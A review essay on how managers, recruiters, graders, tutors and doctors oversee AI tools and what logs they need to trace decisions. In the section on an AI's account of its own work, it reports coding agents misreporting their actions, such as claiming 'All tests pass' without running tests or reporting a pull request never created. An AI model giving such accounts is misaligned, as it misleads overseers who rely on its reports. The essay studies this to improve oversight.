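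This model is most useful for finding where managers lack discretion. A line manager, for example, may have full authority to reject a score but no say in what it measures. Most of the respondents were more senior than line managers; 70 percent were top managers and the rest were executives. They also had reason to present themselves as in charge, and the researchers relied on their recollections without observing any decisions. The boundaries between phases are also loose, since the same remark about auditing how the AI executes a task is used as evidence for both framing and enacting. The questions were about managerial decisions in general, so applying the model to decisions about employees is an extrapolation.

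### Recruiters who feel in control

Recruiters face a similar gap between having the final say and shaping the decision. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025 about their use of generative AI. The participants overwhelmingly felt that they controlled hiring decisions and that AI only helped with low-level tasks.

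Their descriptions of the work suggested otherwise. AI wrote job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics for candidates. It also summarised the interviews, and recruiters often passed the results on with little checking. One recruiter put AI summaries into candidates' files for the hiring manager and said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to review the transcript. A hiring manager who reads such a file makes the final choice based on what the AI selected from the interview.

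Another recruiter used an AI agent to screen applicants and could "almost blindly" move the 15 percent it approved to the next stage. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the agent did only what she told it to. Her instructions did give her some control, but being responsible would not be enough for her to know whether the agent had followed them well or whether the other 85 percent included good candidates.

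A recruitment director described how his team used an AI-generated rubric without noticing that its seventh item did not belong, which led to inappropriate rankings of candidates. Checking each candidate's score against the rubric would not have revealed the problem, because the rubric itself was wrong. In Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis's terms, the mistake occurred in framing, while the recruiters were focused on evaluating.

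Recruiters often had little choice about using AI. One said her company had set a corporate goal for the following year of using AI to be more productive. Some doubted that they could still work without it. A junior recruiter worried that she would be unable to do her job if she lost access to ChatGPT. Such dependence would make it hard for her to check its work independently.

Surati and colleagues interviewed only 22 people, all of whom had to be users of generative AI. Of the 560 people they approached on LinkedIn, 19 took part, and they recruited the other three through acquaintances and referrals. They did not compare the AI's summaries with the interviews or follow the people hired, so the study can't show that hiring got worse, although one recruiter blamed AI for higher staff turnover. Some participants did, however, describe both firm control and weak checking in the same conversation.

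Kalff and Simbeck studied German human resources (HR) professionals through 14 expert interviews, three group discussions and a February 2025 survey of 410 HR managers. These professionals often wanted AI to do preliminary screening or make recommendations, and people to make the final decisions. Of the 410 managers surveyed, 183 used AI tools informally, whatever their employer's policy. Employers can hardly arrange oversight of tools they don't know their managers are using. Respondents also ranked efficiency and cost savings among their employers' main reasons for adopting AI, but careful checking uses up some of the time saved.

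In Germany, both managers and works councils, which employees elect to represent them, can question such a system. The councils have a legal say over technology that can monitor staff performance or behaviour. They can demand an explanation of how a tool works before anyone uses it, when changing its design is still fairly easy. A consultant to works councils told Kalff and Simbeck that some global companies move HR functions to service centres abroad to avoid negotiating with works councils.

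Managers also use generative AI to write appraisals. *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse* (Dellarocas, 2026) argues that most companies use it to produce polished versions of traditional written reviews faster. Better prose adds no evidence about the employee and may make a poorly supported review harder to recognise. Employees may also care whose judgement they are reading. Marót et al. (2026) quote a Reddit user who wrote, "I want to know what my manager thinks of my performance, not AI."

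*The Role of AI in Performance Appraisal* (Pan, Froese and Xue, 2025) reports three scenario-based experiments with 1,002 participants and a survey of another 321 people. How an appraisal procedure divided decision-making power between AI and people significantly affected employees' satisfaction. Satisfaction does not establish that an appraisal is accurate, however, since an employee can be satisfied with one that is generous but wrong.

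### Why satisfaction is weak evidence of oversight

A people manager oversees an AI tool and also uses it to exercise power over others, and these roles can conflict. CEC European Managers' *Supervisors or System Stewards* (2026), a statement from a federation of managers' associations, holds that managers remain responsible for the effects of these systems even when software carries out daily control. But when a score is wrong, the employee loses the shift or the bonus, and the manager may never hear about it. Investigating every doubtful score also leaves a manager less time for other work.

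Managers can also use their power to correct records for their own benefit. Workers told Cheon and Erickson that managers could edit the activity data to clear a false report of idleness. One worker said managers also hid hours in the system so that poor throughput figures would not reflect badly on them. Such managers have the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer, but not necessarily the fitting intentions. Giving them more power to override the system would not help, because the editing function that lets them correct errors also lets them protect themselves.

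Managers' satisfaction with a tool is weak evidence that they oversee it well. Suppose two managers each receive 100 scores, ten of which are wrong. One approves them all in an hour, while the other spends two days asking questions and finds seven of the errors. The first manager will probably report that the tool speeds up decisions, and may believe that it improves them. The second oversaw the tool far better but has more reason to complain about it.

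Dissatisfaction proves little either, since a manager may resent an accurate score that contradicts a favourable opinion of an employee. Telling good oversight from bad requires knowing which outputs were wrong, as researchers do in their experiments on hiring and lending. Managers can learn some of this through everyday checks. The recruiter who forwarded 15 percent of applicants could read 50 randomly chosen applications that her agent had rejected. If she found five strong candidates among them, she would have good reason to change her instructions, even if she felt in control.

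## How subject-matter experts experience reviewing AI recommendations

Many subject-matter experts used to do the task the AI now does, so they can compare its recommendations with their own judgement. For example, a lecturer who oversees an AI grader can also mark the exam. But much of what these experts know is hard to put into words, which makes it hard to compare with a score, and they may lose some of that knowledge if they stop doing the task.

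### Comparing a recommendation with tacit knowledge

Knowledge is tacit if a person can use it but can't fully explain it. Suppose an AI risk score puts a patient low in the emergency queue, but the doctor thinks the patient looks grey and is answering questions too slowly. The doctor has seen similar patients deteriorate and is worried, but can't say exactly which sign matters. The software lists age, heart rate and blood pressure as the factors that contributed most to the score. The list may be accurate, but the doctor needs to know whether the system had any information about how the patient looks. The doctor has good reason to overrule the score if it didn't, and weaker reason if a nurse had already entered those signs.

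Lists like this come from explainable AI, a field that develops techniques for describing how a system works or why it produced an output. In the University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) reviewed why these techniques rarely help experts. Researchers at first developed mostly technical methods for a narrow group of technical users, and only later turned to people such as doctors and social workers. An engineer debugging a model may want to know which inputs carry the most weight, but an expert wants to know whether to follow this recommendation in this case. Many experts reject the explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task.

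Explanations can also make experts too trusting. An explanation may name the factors behind a prediction without showing why they matter, and experts tend to accept it if the prediction matches their intuition. Air traffic controllers relied more on automation when its output matched their expectations. Experts are therefore likely to check least carefully when they and the AI have made the same mistake. In a healthcare study that Simkute cites, very detailed explanations led users to assume that the system reasoned as they did, and they relied on it too much. Language models can now explain a recommendation in ordinary medical English, but developers have found that an agent's account of its own actions can be wrong, and a doctor has no code to check it against.

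New software can also remove cues that experts rely on. When paper mills automated production, operators lost the smells and sounds that had helped them diagnose faults. Weather forecasters who had to adapt to automation felt more passive and cut off from their preferred ways of analysing data. Burgess and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Simkute, observed clinicians and found that new AI tools did not incorporate the other sources clinicians use, such as recent journal articles and the norms of their own hospital, so the clinicians had to combine these with the recommendation themselves. In an older study, physicians learned to adjust automated monitors to suit their routines, but this took effort, so they avoided the system when they were busiest.

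Novices tend to accept too much of an AI's advice, while experienced professionals are more sceptical and sometimes reject advice that is better than their own judgement. In one study, emergency dispatchers were still checking a new automated system by hand six months after it arrived. Whether this checking was worthwhile depends on how often the system was wrong.

Much of this evidence comes from aviation and industrial control, and some of it dates from the 1980s and 1990s. Simkute acknowledges that applying it to AI involves extrapolation. The evidence is a better guide to how automation changes an expert's work than to how much experts trust today's systems.

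For another part of the thesis, Simkute studied life scientists and AI developers and concluded that, before better explanations, experts need adequate training, continuing contact with a system's developers, and support when they start using it. Training matters partly because of a growing gap between newer experts, who know a lot about AI but less about their field, and older experts, who know their field well but less about AI.

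### When experts share their knowledge and when they hold it back

Developers can't build a useful tool without learning how experts do their work, but they usually have no authority to make an expert talk to them. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, by Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, follows a team of AI developers for four years at a multinational fashion company given the pseudonym Weave. The developers needed to learn from store managers, retail finance managers and supply chain allocators, all of whom worked in other departments. The paper compares two of the team's projects, one in which the developers obtained the knowledge they needed and built a successful tool, and one in which they did not.

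The researchers found that developers learned more from experts when it was clear whose job the task was (jurisdictional clarity), when the task was central to that job (task centrality), and when everyone did it in much the same way (task enactment homogeneity). For example, developers might want to predict how many coats each shop needs. If one team allocates all the coats as its main job and uses a single method, the developers know whom to ask and may learn most of what they need in a few conversations. If 40 store managers each adjust their orders by instinct between other duties, each manager knows part of the answer, and those parts may conflict.

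According to earlier research that Narayanan and colleagues review, experts may also withhold or obscure their knowledge if they think developers want to codify it, because they fear losing power or their jobs. Others would gladly help but can't articulate what they know. An expert who fears replacement may want a credible promise about their job, while one with tacit knowledge may need someone to watch them work. Complaining to the expert's boss is unlikely to help in either case, since experts can regard it as unfair and become less cooperative.

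The same developers worked on both projects, so their skill probably doesn't explain the difference. But the projects will differ in more than these three conditions, so the conditions are a plausible, untested explanation. They matter for oversight because the system will lack whatever developers fail to learn from experts, and the experts who review its recommendations then have to supply that knowledge case by case.

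### Grading tests that an AI has already graded

Experts who review an AI's work may redo it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, when they asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. They ran four co-design workshops, in which prospective users help design a tool. Each had three participants, either psychology researchers or computer science students.

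The participants received a sample solution and had 20 minutes to check the points the AI had awarded to 82 answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to check whether the points were correct, and asked them to think about how they would approach the task in future.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's, but they soon concluded that this was not feasible. "You still had to read everything," one psychologist said. Regrading every answer is the most independent check, but it takes longer than grading without the AI because the overseer also has to compare the results.

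In the discussion afterwards, participants proposed checking only some of the tests. They suggested checking unusual answers and tests with zero or full points, where they expected the AI to do worse, or students it had narrowly failed. Some wanted to pick the tests that were easiest or most fun. The choice affects which errors an overseer can find, since someone who checks only narrow fails will never correct a grade that is too generous, and someone who picks the easiest tests may find few errors of any kind.

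The choice of which tests to check also affected how participants felt. One looked for students who might fail because of an AI error, and had a better experience than the others in the group. Another checked tests with full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away. Participants mostly reported frustration, stress, boredom and uselessness. One felt safer because they could share responsibility with the AI, but another pointed out that somebody has to answer for a grade, and "we can't say it is the AI".

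Faas and colleagues derived four requirements from these discussions and from the paper prototypes the groups made in a second session. Participants wanted clear tasks and responsibilities because they slipped back into old grading habits when they saw a page of student answers. Two groups therefore left out buttons for accepting or rejecting individual tests, and one of them also separated finding errors from fixing them.

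They also wanted to understand the AI's decisions. Their prototypes showed confidence scores and the AI's general grading policy, and highlighted the decisive parts of an answer. One participant thought people graded tests instead of overseeing the AI partly because they lacked information about the system.

One psychologist wanted to make a meaningful contribution by starting with the grades the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". This is a sensible use of limited time if the AI is less confident when it is wrong.

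The remaining requirement was collaboration with other overseers and with the AI. One group designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny or strange student answers, and another added a penguin that danced when a student answered well. Some participants wanted to discuss grades with the AI as they would with a colleague. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may make the work more pleasant but also lead overseers to rely on it too much.

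These requirements describe what people wanted after 20 minutes of an unfamiliar task. The participants had rarely used AI for grading, nobody turned the prototypes into working software, and the researchers studied experiences rather than how many errors people caught.

### The SMART model of work design

The participants' complaints resembled what organisational psychologists have long found about unsatisfying jobs. Faas and colleagues therefore applied the SMART model, which Parker and Knight published in 2024 to bring together decades of research on work design. The model identifies five characteristics of work that affect motivation and job satisfaction. Faas and colleagues derived 12 considerations for designers of oversight interfaces from the model and the workshops.

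| Characteristic | What it means | What designers should consider |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Varied work that draws on different skills and requires problem-solving | Variety of skills; a meaningful contribution |
| Mastery | Knowing what the task is, how it fits into the wider process and how well one is doing | Understanding of the AI; understanding of the overseer's role; feedback on progress and on the effect of interventions |
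| Autonomous | Control over timing, methods and decisions | Choice of when to review; choice of how to monitor and intervene |
| Relational | Contact with others and a sense of contributing to their lives | Relationships with other overseers, with the people affected and with the AI |
| Tolerable | Demands that do not overwhelm people or conflict with each other | A manageable workload; a clear division of tasks between the person and the AI |

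Improving one characteristic can worsen another. A counter that shows how many tests remain unchecked gives overseers feedback, but it may also overwhelm them or make them think they should check everything. Removing the accept button limits their autonomy but makes their role clearer.

Faas and colleagues argue that good work design also supports the four conditions for effective oversight set out by Sterz and colleagues. Understanding the AI contributes to epistemic access, a stimulating task helps people stay attentive, and satisfying work may encourage fitting intentions. Faas and colleagues link the fourth condition, causal power, to the sense of making a meaningful contribution, but this is less convincing because people can have that sense without being able to change anything. Simkute cites an experiment in which people were more satisfied with a social media feed when they had controls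 for adjusting it, even though the controls did nothing.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Most experts who oversee AI do so for much longer than 20 minutes and alongside other work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors over three months to see how oversight work changes over time and how much a better user interface (UI) can improve it. The tutors taught on a university statistics course whose 159 students used an AI learning assistant to discuss exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

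The researchers, who did not run the course, attended the tutors' weekly meetings, held workshops after six and 12 weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires. If each of the eight tutors read five conversations a week, they would read 480 in 12 weeks. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, so the tutors did not read most of them.

Tutors found reviewing the AI's recommendations repetitive. They called it "boring" and "tedious", and after 12 weeks one still described it as "like a chore". The workload was manageable, but one tutor objected that it was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students rather than oversee an AI. The tutors mentioned the task less often in their meetings as the weeks passed.

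The tutors also could not tell whether their feedback had any effect. For the first two months it had none, because the lecturer wanted to establish its quality before exposing students to changes based on it. This protected the students but left the tutors with almost no power to change what the assistant did. In week nine, the researchers used recurring points from the feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly so that it would explain context more briefly and give away less in its hints. The tutors valued this revision, but it was the only one, and they remained unsure whether their later comments mattered.

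The tutors also didn't know exactly what they were trying to achieve. One noticed a problem in one conversation but said "in another chat I see it as the opposite". Faas and colleagues believe no interface can solve this. Someone has to decide how the assistant should behave, for example how much of a solution a hint may reveal. Otherwise each tutor applies a personal standard, and nobody can measure how well tutors detect errors without a shared definition of an error.

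These difficulties fit the findings from Weave. The oversight task was peripheral to the tutors' main job, and the tutors did not agree on how to do it. Narayanan and colleagues would expect developers to struggle to get useful expertise under those conditions, even from willing tutors.

Isolation was the least obvious problem at first. Tutors read anonymised conversations but had no contact with the students, and several felt that their oversight had little effect on students. In the first workshop, they did not complain about a lack of contact with other tutors, perhaps because they had enough of it in the rest of their job. Some had been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels.

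In week nine, the researchers changed the assistant's behaviour and added five features to the interface. Tutors most valued a filter and a page for sharing conversations. The filter let them choose conversations by characteristics such as length and concentrate on those they found interesting, though they could then miss mistakes in the conversations they skipped. The sharing page gave one tutor "a sense of community". Tutors also welcomed an inbox with comments on their own feedback, though one wanted the comments more often and in real time.

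Two features helped less than the researchers had hoped. Tutors had little need for a button that saved conversations for later, because they could already choose when to work, but one used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues. Sending messages to students did not make tutors feel much closer to them, because the students were anonymous and could not reply. It did help some tutors point out specific mistakes directly.

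The tutors' questionnaire ratings only partly match what they said. After the changes, the sense of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. But seven rated the task as relational as before or less so, despite their praise for the sharing page. The researchers suspect that a little contact made the tutors notice how much was still missing. With eight people, about three weeks of use and six changes introduced together, the ratings can't show which change had which effect. The approaching end of the semester may also have made the work feel more burdensome.

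Some tutors enjoyed the task because they learned from it, including from how the assistant answered students' questions. Faas and colleagues see a risk in designing oversight to teach more. A tutor who learns how to explain statistics from the assistant is less able to judge independently whether the assistant explains it well.

### Whether experts lose skill when AI helps them

Experts can also lose independent judgement through lack of practice. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how well doctors who regularly used such a system performed without it.

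Four Polish clinics introduced the AI in late 2021. From then on, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether doctors used it. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in about the three months before its introduction with those performed without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). That is six fewer patients per hundred, with a margin of error running from roughly two to ten. The rate fell at all four clinics, and the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

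Even with the AI switched on, the rate was only 25.3 percent. This was higher than on days without AI but lower than before the AI arrived, although the second difference was not statistically significant. If the doctors really had lost skill, trials that randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI could overstate its benefit, because the doctors examining patients without it may already have got worse through using it on others.

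Budzyń and colleagues list many limitations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. The patients in the two periods may therefore have differed in ways the data do not capture. Doctors may also have worked faster, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. The largest falls occurred at the two clinics with the highest initial rates, which might have dropped anyway. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, barely changed.

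Outside experts had similar doubts. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, who advised caution about concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

Others disputed what a decline would mean. In a letter to the journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called it "skill reallocation". If a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may get less practice at spotting them and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding which growths matter. They distinguished this gradual shift from automation bias, which researchers can test by giving doctors wrong advice. They considered reallocation unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills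 doctors need if the AI is absent or misleading. Their account is plausible, but the Polish study did not test whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were more worried. They cited an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the bowel lining when AI was on, and suggested that doctors may wait for the AI's marks instead of searching for growths themselves. Trainees who learn this way might never learn to search systematically. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that the effect on trainees needed study, and described their own work as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

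A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss in how often doctors detected polyps, or growths, at least 5 millimetres across. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

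| Share of colonoscopies in which doctors found such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Six doctors did worse after the AI phase, five did better and two stayed about the same. The trial can't rule out a modest lasting decline, especially among the less experienced doctors, some of whom performed few examinations in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the trial's margin of error excludes a lasting decline as large as the Polish study's main estimate, although the two studies counted different growths.

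Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies may differ because the Polish doctors still used AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If so, the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, so this explanation remains untested.

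A temporary loss could still matter for oversight. Hospitals that adopt such a system will usually keep it, so doctors are most likely to work without it during an outage, when their situation resembles that of the Polish doctors on a day without AI. Even when the system works, only the doctor can find the growths it misses.

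## What each group needs to be able to trace

When an AI-supported decision turns out badly, someone has to work out what happened. Suppose an AI risk score places a patient 11th in an emergency queue, the doctor moves the patient up to second, and the family of someone who then waited longer complains. The hospital needs to know what information the system received, how it processed that information, why the score was low and what the doctor changed, and each of these questions requires a different kind of record.

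### Four kinds of record

The log for this patient might contain the following entries.

| Record | Question | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Where did the information come from? | 14:02. Heart rate 96, blood pressure 118/74, from the nurse's form. Latest blood test: eight months old. |
| Steps | What did the system do? | 14:03. Model version 4.2. Requested today's blood test, got no reply in 30 seconds, continued without it. Score 0.18, 11th in queue. |
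| Reasons | Why did it give this output? | Factors that lowered the score most: age 34, normal blood pressure. |
| Decisions | Who accepted or changed it? | 14:09. Dr Rossi moved the patient from 11th to 2nd. Comment: "Grey, slow to answer." |

The low score looks sound to someone who reads only the reasons. They need the inputs and steps to see that the system never received today's blood test, and the doctor's comment to learn how the patient looked.

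Researchers have mostly worked on these records separately. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) draws on distinct lines of research into where data comes from, which sources an AI's answers are based on, how to monitor agents and how to debug failed runs.

An agent's input record has to cover its memory as well as new data. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), which examines an agent that can send messages and change files for its user, therefore defines traceability as more than ordinary logging. If such an agent emails the wrong client, it may have used an address saved during a task weeks earlier, and a log of today's session would not explain the mistake.

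A chronological list of an agent's steps does not show which step led to which. If an agent reads a settings file, opens a web page and then deletes a folder, the instruction to delete could have come from the file or the page. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes software that works out these dependencies from an agent's log and draws them as a graph. The work is preliminary, and researchers still lack a benchmark for checking whether the links are right.

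Decision records need to distinguish what the AI recommended from what a person decided. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose linked records of the source data, the recommendation, the decision and the effects of the action. Hospitals can learn from such records if they later find out who was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) compared radiologists' decisions about blood clots in the lung with follow-up scans. Judged by the scans, radiologists were more likely to be right when they diagnosed a clot the AI had missed than when they rejected a clot it had reported. A log that kept only the final diagnosis would not have shown this difference.

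*AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) offers a scale from 0 to 4 for how traceable a result is. A result scores 1 if the claims about its sources and checks are unsupported, 3 if people could reconstruct both, and 4 only if an independent reviewer has done so. The top score is demanding, but an organisation may not discover a gap in its logs until someone tries to use them.

### What developers, managers and experts look for

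No study appears to have asked developers, people managers and subject-matter experts the same questions about traceability. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) comes closest. Its researchers interviewed 20 people between April and November 2025 and asked them whether they mainly used AI outputs, developed or validated models, or oversaw projects involving AI. These categories only partly match the three groups, because someone who oversees an AI project may not manage any employees.

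*HADA* (2025), a design for loan decisions at a bank, gives different roles access to different records. An audit manager can read the full path of a decision, the model version and the values that went into it, while someone who wants to complain gets an explanation in plain language. Specialists in credit risk, compliance and data science checked the roles in three workshops. Their review makes the design plausible but doesn't establish what people in each role would use, so the comparison between groups has to rest on separate studies.

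Developers mostly want to be able to reconstruct what happened and diagnose problems. In Stolze and Strässle's survey, 15 of 50 respondents wanted support with monitoring and traceability tools. One interviewee considered a system operationally explainable if someone could diagnose it on demand. An engineering manager they interviewed could no longer change parts of a system because he couldn't trace "why they are now where they are". An ordinary version history would show who changed a line and when, but not necessarily what the agent was trying to achieve.

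The evidence on managers is thinner. The OECD's survey found concern about unclear accountability and tools whose logic managers could not follow, but it doesn't show what record would have helped. Some research on managers is also about a different job. For example, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues studied product managers at Microsoft, who direct a product rather than evaluate staff.

People managers' duties suggest that they need to trace a score to the facts and decisions behind it. If a junior lawyer asks why her performance score fell, the partner needs to know that she replied late to 18 emails, that 14 of them arrived while she was in court, who approved the score, and who decided that email speed should count. A version number and a list of processing steps would not give her a useful answer. The decision to count email speed may be years old, so a log that begins when the model runs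 will leave it out.

Subject-matter experts want evidence they can weigh against what they already know. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) found that workers wanted different support depending on whether the AI was helping them verify a judgement, think through an uncertain case or learn how to decide. Detailed explanations could slow experts down, but trainees could get too little guidance from brief ones. One participant said of current systems, "Right now, it's all the same," and sketched separate designs for experts and trainees.

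Experts may also want to trace whether the software still does what they intended, which technical logs don't show. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (2026) considers teachers who use AI to build learning software. A teacher might ask for a tutor that questions pupils without giving them the answers, and would need to know whether that requirement was kept as the software was planned, generated and checked. The paper's questions for such a system include which stage inferred a requirement and what a template added. A log could show that every stage ran without error even though a template had added a button that reveals the answer.

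| Group | What they look for | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The steps that led to a fault, and what changed | Survey and interviews on diagnosing systems and on traceability tools | They care less than managers about who approved a result |
| People managers | Grounds for a decision, and who answers for it | Survey figures on unclear accountability and logic | A record of inputs and approvals would ease these concerns |
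| Subject-matter experts | Evidence in the terms of their own field | Interviews and workshops on explanations | They would choose this over a full list of steps |

### Three meanings of transparency

People who agree that a system should be transparent may want different records. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, came across this problem while testing a method for working out what human oversight a new AI system needs. Their 24 participants, 17 of them computer science students, each analysed two imaginary medical systems, one that helped write treatment plans and one that generated follow-up summaries. They used a standard method for one system, working from goals to requirements, and an extended method for the other, in which they first identified how the system worked, what roles people had and where responsibility might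 be unclear.

Two experts then rated the documents on a five-point scale without knowing which method had produced each one. The extended method scored higher on six of seven measures. Consistency, for example, rose from 3.67 to 4.46. Only process traceability, or how well a reader can follow the reasoning that led to a requirement, fell, from 3.79 to 3.71. That is a difference of about two rating points in total across 24 documents, so it is weak evidence that the method made traceability worse.

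The participants, however, thought the extended method had made their reasoning easier to trace, rating that statement 4.08 out of 5 on average, where 5 meant strong agreement. Mao and colleagues suggest that people may have used the extra steps in their heads without writing down all the connections. They also suspect that their instructions were not clear enough about how to record them. People can easily overrate a record of their own reasoning because they remember what is missing from it.

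Some participants took transparency to mean being able to trace the reasoning, and others to mean being able to interpret the AI's output or see what people had decided. These meanings roughly match the records of steps, reasons and decisions. A team could therefore agree to require transparency and build a log that serves only one of these meanings. The study concerned requirements documents rather than the logs of working systems, so it can't show how often this happens.

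### An AI's account of its own work

Many overseers rely on a record that the AI wrote. For example, when a coding agent finishes a task, it usually sends the developer a message about what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with the logs from a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The software around the agent writes these logs automatically, so they don't depend on the agent's description of its work.

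On average, a message referred to 9.4 percent of the agent's actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims. But the messages also gave little idea of the work as a whole. When an AI model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the message alone, it scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Messages were only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code, so an incomplete message is only a weak sign that the developer will change the code.

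Some messages contained claims with no matching action. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files without running them. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code), but its log contained no command to create one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not reliably measure how common such claims are. They had an AI model compare claims with the logs, but when they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56 percent. Most of the model's errors favoured the agent.

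When an agent followed its plan, its message matched the log fairly well, but the further the agent departed from the plan, the more its message tended to resemble the plan instead. Developers who save time by checking the plan and the agent's summary but not the code may miss this, because the two can agree even when the work differs from them. The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it shows a tendency in the messages but doesn't measure how many statements were false.

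An AI's account of its reasons is harder to check than its account of its actions. An overseer can use a log to check whether an agent ran the tests it claims to have run, but not whether it chose a design for its simplicity. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite two papers from 2023 which found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that the explanation, the validation and the statement of confidence that justify an action may all come from the system that acted.

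Overseers can test a stated reason by changing the input. If hiring software attributes an applicant's low rank to a lack of experience, a recruiter can add five years of experience to a copy of the application and run it again. If the rank stays the same, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete. With generative AI, the recruiter would have to repeat the test several times, because the same input can produce different outputs.

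### Why a fuller log can be less informative

More logging may help, but it also gives people more to read. Long and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, of roughly 3,200 words for a single user task. Reading that much would take more than 13 minutes at the average speed they give, 238 words a minute.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people use such records by asking 12 employees of a large technology company to try Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. Participants found the text repetitive and had trouble picking it up again after doing something else. In a task comparing the cost of aquarium passes with daily tickets, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a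 participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two.

The last of the three studies tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A longer record can encourage this mistake because it contains more sensible steps around the wrong one, but a summary may leave out the wrong step altogether.

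Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, had more success by organising the record around readers' questions. They first interviewed 16 people, from non-technical users to developers, about OpenClaw and similar agents. Participants were often unsure what an agent had changed on their computer, or whether uninstalling it would undo those changes. They wanted a way to audit the agent afterwards as well as warnings beforehand. One asked for "a summary of what is still there now, not just a log".

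Peng and Li's prototype, AgentTrace, has five views: a timeline, the files and services the agent touched, the permissions it acted under, what prompted each action, and which changes remain. If an agent installs a software package, for instance, an ordinary log might contain only the command. AgentTrace would also show that a third-party extension requested the package, that the user did not confirm the installation, and that the package is still on the computer.

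Twelve other people examined three invented tasks using both the prototype and a chat-style summary with a simplified log.

| Measure | Summary and simple log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about what the agent did | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions identified (out of 5) | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Plan for checking and undoing changes (out of 4) | 1.6 | 3.4 |

These are large differences for such a small test, but the questions closely matched the information AgentTrace was built to display. Participants also saw each task in both interfaces, so they may have remembered answers from one while using the other.

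The two studies probably reached different results partly because they set people different tasks. Peng and Li mostly asked participants what an agent had done, which a good record can show directly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants whether the agent's answer was correct, which could depend on a web page the agent never opened. In the emergency department, a well-organised log would quickly show a doctor that the blood test was missing, but the doctor would still have to judge whether that mattered.

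### Logging duties and the monitoring of employees

The EU's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties start on the same dates as the Act's oversight duties.

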